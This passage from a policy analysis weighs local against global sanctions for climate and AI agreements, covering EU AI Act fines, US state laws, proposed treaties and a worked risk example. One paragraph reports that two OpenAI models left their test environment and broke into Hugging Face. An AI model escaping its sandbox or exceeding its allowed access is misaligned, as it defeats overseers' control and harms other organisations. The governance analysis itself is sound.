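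A levy on imports also doesn't prevent some kinds of leakage. It doesn't help European producers selling in other markets, where their competitors still pay nothing. A foreign company can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting its total emissions. The levy doesn't prevent leakage caused by lower fuel prices either.

The EU's levy can also cause political trouble. Writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that many developing countries objected at the conference to the effects of such trade measures. If exporters see the levy mainly as protection for European industry, it could make a later global agreement harder to reach. Using some of the revenue to help poorer exporters cut their emissions might reduce this problem, much as the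 Montreal Protocol's fund made a strict treaty easier to accept.

Even if a levy stopped all leakage, outsiders would still enjoy a more stable climate without contributing to it. This part of the objection is harder to answer. One reply is Ostrom's point that cutting emissions also brings local benefits, but these won't cover the cost of every necessary cut. The other is to add global sanctions later, which could work but means accepting that local sanctions are only a first step.

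Given this objection, the 2013 result therefore does not show that local fines are enough to protect the climate. The objection is much weaker against the narrower claim that small groups can start enforcing rules sooner, because how soon they can start depends mainly on how many founders an institution needs.

### Advice for people drafting an agreement

The most reliable advice is to use an authority that can already impose fines, whatever its level. The EU and California built their carbon markets on existing powers. An agreement among governments can require each government to fine its own companies, which is easier than asking an international body to fine governments. The agreement still needs a way to deal with governments that don't comply.

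Where there is no such authority, it is wise to keep the number of required founders small. The models support this, and the shipping talks show that a proposal with majority support can still fail to reach a high threshold. An agreement with few founders can still cover a large area. If a few parties cause most of the harm or buy most of the exports, the Montreal Protocol suggests starting with them, under rules that let others join. A neighbourhood of small emitters might be easier to organise but would achieve far less.

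When harm crosses borders, an agreement should also include a way to influence outsiders, such as a levy, a tariff or help with the cost of joining. The 2013 model can't support this advice, because its groups have no outsiders who benefit. The evidence comes from Nordhaus's simulations and the Montreal Protocol, so one can be fairly confident that such measures increase participation, but much less confident that they would be strong enough to secure deep emission cuts.

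As with the regional shipping charges, local penalties should stay in place until global ones are working. The overlap costs little if companies can deduct one charge from the other.

The models don't justify setting a treaty's founding threshold at 25%, or predicting that regional agreements would reproduce the gap between 0.05% and 56.6% in the 2013 results. Comparing five real agreements can't establish the right level of sanctions either, because the agreements also differ in cost, technology and politics. If a proposed agreement looks good only under one model's settings, its drafters should treat it as an experiment and set a date for reviewing whether the penalties are changing behaviour.

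## Choosing the level of sanctions in an AI agreement

Vasconcelos and colleagues built the 2013 model with climate agreements in mind. No published study appears to have used it or a similar model to compare local and global sanctions on AI developers.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) uses an evolutionary game to study when people will follow ethical AI principles that require some sacrifice. It recommends coordinating in small groups, where cooperating takes little sacrifice and the perceived risk of failure is high, but it doesn't address who should impose fines. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) cites the 2013 model and studies rewards and penalties for developers, but it doesn't compare local with global ones. A later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*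 (2022), warns that penalising unsafe developers unconditionally can make society worse off in a short race, because it holds back useful innovation. This is a reason to try fines in one place first, since a badly designed global fine would do damage everywhere.

Any advice about AI therefore requires checking the model's assumptions one by one. The first is that the same players contribute, defect and pay for sanctions. In AI, developers decide how much to spend on safety, but governments set up and pay for the sanctioning institutions, so developers can't undermine a regulator by declining to fund it, the way second-order free-riders do in the model. But governments can still free-ride on each other. A strict government pays for enforcement and may lose companies to its neighbours, while they get some of the extra safety.

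### Who can penalise AI developers now

Penalties for AI developers at the end of 2026 are all local:

| Rule | Who faces a penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU market, wherever they are based | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier AI law | The largest developers | $1 million per violation |
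| New York's frontier AI law (from 2027) | The largest developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| China's generative AI rules | Services offered to the public in China | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |
| White House accord | Nobody | None |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Nobody | None proposed so far |

The EU has the strongest fines. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models, demand documents, examine the models and order changes (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

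If complying costs 1% of turnover, a fine of 3% is three times that cost, the same ratio as in the 2013 model. Breaking the rules would then be cheaper than complying if the AI Office caught fewer than a third of breaches.

Catching breaches may be the harder part. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and on 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler,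 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

American state fines are far smaller than the EU's. California's law, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million in the EU but only $1 million per violation in California. The smaller fine might still deter a company if it damaged the company's reputation, but skipping safety tests could easily save more than the fine. Congress could also override the state laws.

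China's 2023 rules on generative AI let the authorities issue warnings, order corrections, suspend services and block foreign ones. Fines come from the country's cybersecurity and data laws. The rules deal mostly with content and personal data, so they provide little evidence of how China would treat a developer that neglected the risk of a catastrophic accident.

The two newest international and national initiatives have no penalties. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as companies policing themselves. In the 2013 model, a company that keeps its promises under the accord would be a cooperator,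 but there would be no punishers. This could change, because the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. The announcement mentions no penalty for a country or company that doesn't meet these aims.

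Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is also putting this agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home. Starting globally rather than locally may avoid a British law that later conflicts with international rules, but if the talks stall, Britain will have neither an agreement nor a dedicated law. They could easily stall because the plan needs the support of both the United States and China, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out.

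### The case for starting locally

The EU didn't need American or Chinese consent to pass the AI Act. Local institutions in the 2013 model have the same advantage.

Large groups of countries can take much longer to reach a trade agreement than small ones. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) report in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, whereas 125 countries took 91 months in the round that began in 1986. The later round also covered many more subjects, so the number of countries explains only part of the delay. AI talks may be slower still. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations to take longer when a few states have much more at stake in a technology than the rest, or know much more about it.

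Local fines are also easier to collect than international ones, and a treaty on AI might not include any fines. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement between NATO's members and China to cap the computing power used to train a model. Finke expects signatories to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless they can physically stop each other's AI projects. The choice may then be between local fines and a global agreement with no fines, a comparison that favors local institutions much more than the one in the 2013 model.

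The EU's fines also reach further than those of the model's local institutions, because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that supply the European market. For a developer that earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, losing that market would cost nearly seven times the maximum fine of 3%. One large market can therefore influence developers in places that have no penalties of their own.

The last advantage is being able to learn by trying different rules. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that when rules spread by imitation, a population can try several sets of rules at once and the better ones can replace the worse. Regulators could compare what different reporting rules cost and how many incidents each reveals. They can learn much less about which rules prevent a catastrophe, because they can't wait for several catastrophes to make the comparison.

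### Where local sanctions fall short

The 2013 model confines each loss to the group that misses its target, but an AI accident may also harm other groups. In the Hugging Face break-in, one company's models harmed another organisation. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could harm people on every continent.

Suppose there are 12 leading developers, four in each of three jurisdictions, and each independently has a 95% chance of meeting a safety standard. There is an 81% chance that all four developers in a given jurisdiction meet it, but only a 54% chance that all 12 do. A jurisdiction whose own developers all meet the standard would still face any danger from the other eight developers.

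Local fines can still be useful. If any careless developer might cause an accident, each developer that becomes careful removes one possible source, even if no one else changes. In the climate game, by contrast, contributions achieve nothing until they reach a shared target. Local fines also suit the many AI harms that are mostly local, such as those from a biased hiring system.

The objection is stronger if the danger comes from a race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a pause in AI development agreed by the United States and China, and concludes that both countries benefit if both hold back, but that a country is exposed if it does so alone. Strict local rules might then only help a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. A government that fears this will either keep its fines low or not enforce them.

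Companies can also move, or threaten to. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that industry figures warn that development could shift to less restrictive jurisdictions. Companies have an interest in saying this, and moving their headquarters wouldn't free them from rules that apply to everyone selling in a market. The threat is more credible for rules on where and how developers train models. A developer could train a dangerous model in a lax jurisdiction and use it only there, and a European rule about products sold in Europe would do little to prevent that.

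Some of the riskiest systems may fall outside civilian law. The AI Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions across its sample. Stricter fines on companies wouldn't close this gap, because the state that imposes the fines is also the developer or customer.

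The small number of leading developers also weakens the case for local sanctions. With 12 developers and the 2013 model's 25% founding threshold, a local institution would need one supporter in a group of four, and a global one would need three among all 12. Suppose each developer independently had a 6% chance of supporting sanctions, in line with the model, where mutation sustains an average of six punishers among 100 players. A given group would have at least one supporter about 22% of the time, and the 12 developers would include at least three about 3% of the time. With 100 players, the chance of finding the 25 supporters needed for a global institution would be less than one in a billion. A local institution would therefore be about seven times as likely to start as a global one with 12 developers, compared with hundreds of millions of times as likely with 100 players. If only four developers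 mattered, they could all be in one group, and the two designs would be the same. The number is smaller still if the founders are governments. A pause between the United States and China would need just two, although either could block it.

### One body or many

Scholars were debating how far to centralise AI governance before any of the current penalties existed. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues for a single international organisation that would begin as a forum for discussing policy and gradually take on a larger role in regulation. The paper concludes that a body with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would suit AI best.

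Cihon and colleagues were less sure. They found that one body can save money, spare poorer countries from attending dozens of meetings, and influence other organisations. For example, environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. But a central body can also be slow to set up and hard to change, and lobbyists have only one institution to win over. It may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because countries with leading AI industries may refuse to join under strict rules.

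Having many bodies lets governments and companies choose the weakest one. It can also help when one body is deadlocked, as when campaigners against landmines left a stalled forum and won a treaty elsewhere. Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, work together and fill gaps before deciding how far to centralise. They also considered a badly designed central body worse than fragmentation. That is a good reason to design the body carefully, but a weaker reason to wait when the technology is changing this fast.

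The evidence on local and global sanctioning institutions comes mostly from trade and the environment, where there is usually time to build another institution if one fails. If an AI accident could be irreversible, a slow start is a more serious problem than it was in trade. This strengthens the case for acting locally now, and also for setting global rules without unnecessary delay.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed that an international organisation set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions, while each national regulator licenses and penalises its own developers. To put pressure on governments, certified countries would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling them advanced chips.

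Trager and colleagues also suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that left enforcement to others would then lose its access to the market. In effect, this is a penalty for second-order free-riding. The 2013 model has no such penalty, but in experiments it made punishment funds much more stable. However, the rule creates a new tipping point. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others might follow and the scheme could lose this rule or collapse entirely, much as the model's global institution stops working when the 25th punisher gives up.

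Trager and colleagues recommend considering an agreement that starts with a smaller group of countries and is meant to expand. This may be the only agreement possible in the near term, and it may encourage other countries to negotiate. The plan looks more workable for products than for models because, as they acknowledge, software is harder to control than physical goods. Even for products, it's difficult to check which AI system contributed to an imported good.

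Later proposals cover almost the whole range between one body and many. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments certify private bodies, which would compete to oversee developers. Developers would receive some protection from lawsuits in return. Competition could produce better rules, but developers might choose whichever body had the weakest requirements. The scheme therefore still needs a government above these bodies that is willing to withdraw a lax one's certificate.

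Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a federal, polycentric system in which governments, companies, the public and AI systems check each other's power. They assume a liberal democracy with a market economy and leave other political systems for separate study. Their proposal might help the United States or the EU divide powers internally, but it can't show how to reach an agreement that includes China.

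Finke's agreement is more centralised, though it also changes over time. Signatories would accept the cap on computing power for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to raise the cap. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. Domestic laws would be valuable under the treaty because they would remain in force if it ended. Without them, developers could go from a global limit to no limit in four months.

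### Three jurisdictions and one treaty

To compare the two approaches, suppose that the 12 developers in jurisdictions A, B and C all lack proper safeguards at first. Any fine that applies to a developer is large enough to make it comply. There are two possible plans:

- **One treaty.** Nobody imposes a fine until all three jurisdictions agree. From then on, every developer complies.
- **Local fines first.** A starts to fine its four developers immediately, and B does the same after two years. C does nothing until all three adopt common rules, under which each jurisdiction fines its own developers.

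One simple measure of risk is the number of developer-years without safeguards. If the treaty takes four years, waiting for it leaves 12 developers without safeguards for all four, or 48 developer-years. With local fines, eight developers lack safeguards for the first two years and four lack them for the next two, which makes 24 developer-years. If each of these developer-years carried a 1% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident in the four years would be 38% while waiting for a treaty and 21% with local fines.

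Local fines might delay common rules, for example because A and B feel less urgency once their own developers are safe. After the first two years, each further year without common rules adds only four developer-years, so the second plan can tolerate a long delay, but a much shorter one if developers move. The last column of the table assumes that half the developers in A and B move to C as soon as their jurisdiction starts fining them, and that C's rules don't apply to them.

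| Time a treaty would take | Latest time for common rules if nobody moves | Latest time if half of A's and B's developers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 years | 10 years | 5.5 years |
| 6 years | 16 years | 8.5 years |

If every developer moved, local fines would achieve nothing, and any delay to the common rules would make the second plan worse than the treaty. Fines on sales are therefore much safer than fines based on a developer's location. A and B could also fine C's developers, which would make some of them comply before C's government agreed to anything.

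The table also assumes that a developer without safeguards is equally dangerous every year. If the danger doubled each year, as it might with rapidly improving AI, the last years before common rules would matter most. If the alternative were a four-year treaty and nobody moved, the common rules would have to arrive in a little over five years instead of ten. *Agreements Have a Clock* identifies a related limit on pauses, which last only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. A plan that starts locally needs a date for the common rules, and governments should base that date on how fast AI is improving.

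A race could cancel the gains from local fines. Suppose that once A and B both impose fines, C's four developers see a chance to take the lead, and each becomes three times as dangerous. Together they would then pose as much danger as all 12 developers did at the start. Before relying on local fines, A and B would need a way to prevent this, such as limiting C's access to advanced chips.

Starting locally is better than starting with one treaty if the treaty would be slow, fines apply in the markets where developers sell, and restraint in A and B doesn't make C more reckless. C also has to join eventually. Access to A's and B's markets might persuade it, as in the plan by Trager and colleagues, and A and B could make joining easier by writing similar rules from the start, so that C's developers don't have to satisfy two incompatible sets. A treaty would be better if all three governments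 were ready to sign within a year or two and could verify each other's compliance, because it would cover C's developers from the day it took effect.

In 2026 the EU most resembles A, except that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so its fines depend on those developers wanting to sell in Europe. The White House could take the place of B by making the accord binding, with penalties larger than what a company saves by breaking it. That would need no other country's consent, and it would put many of the leading developers under a government that can inspect their laboratories directly.
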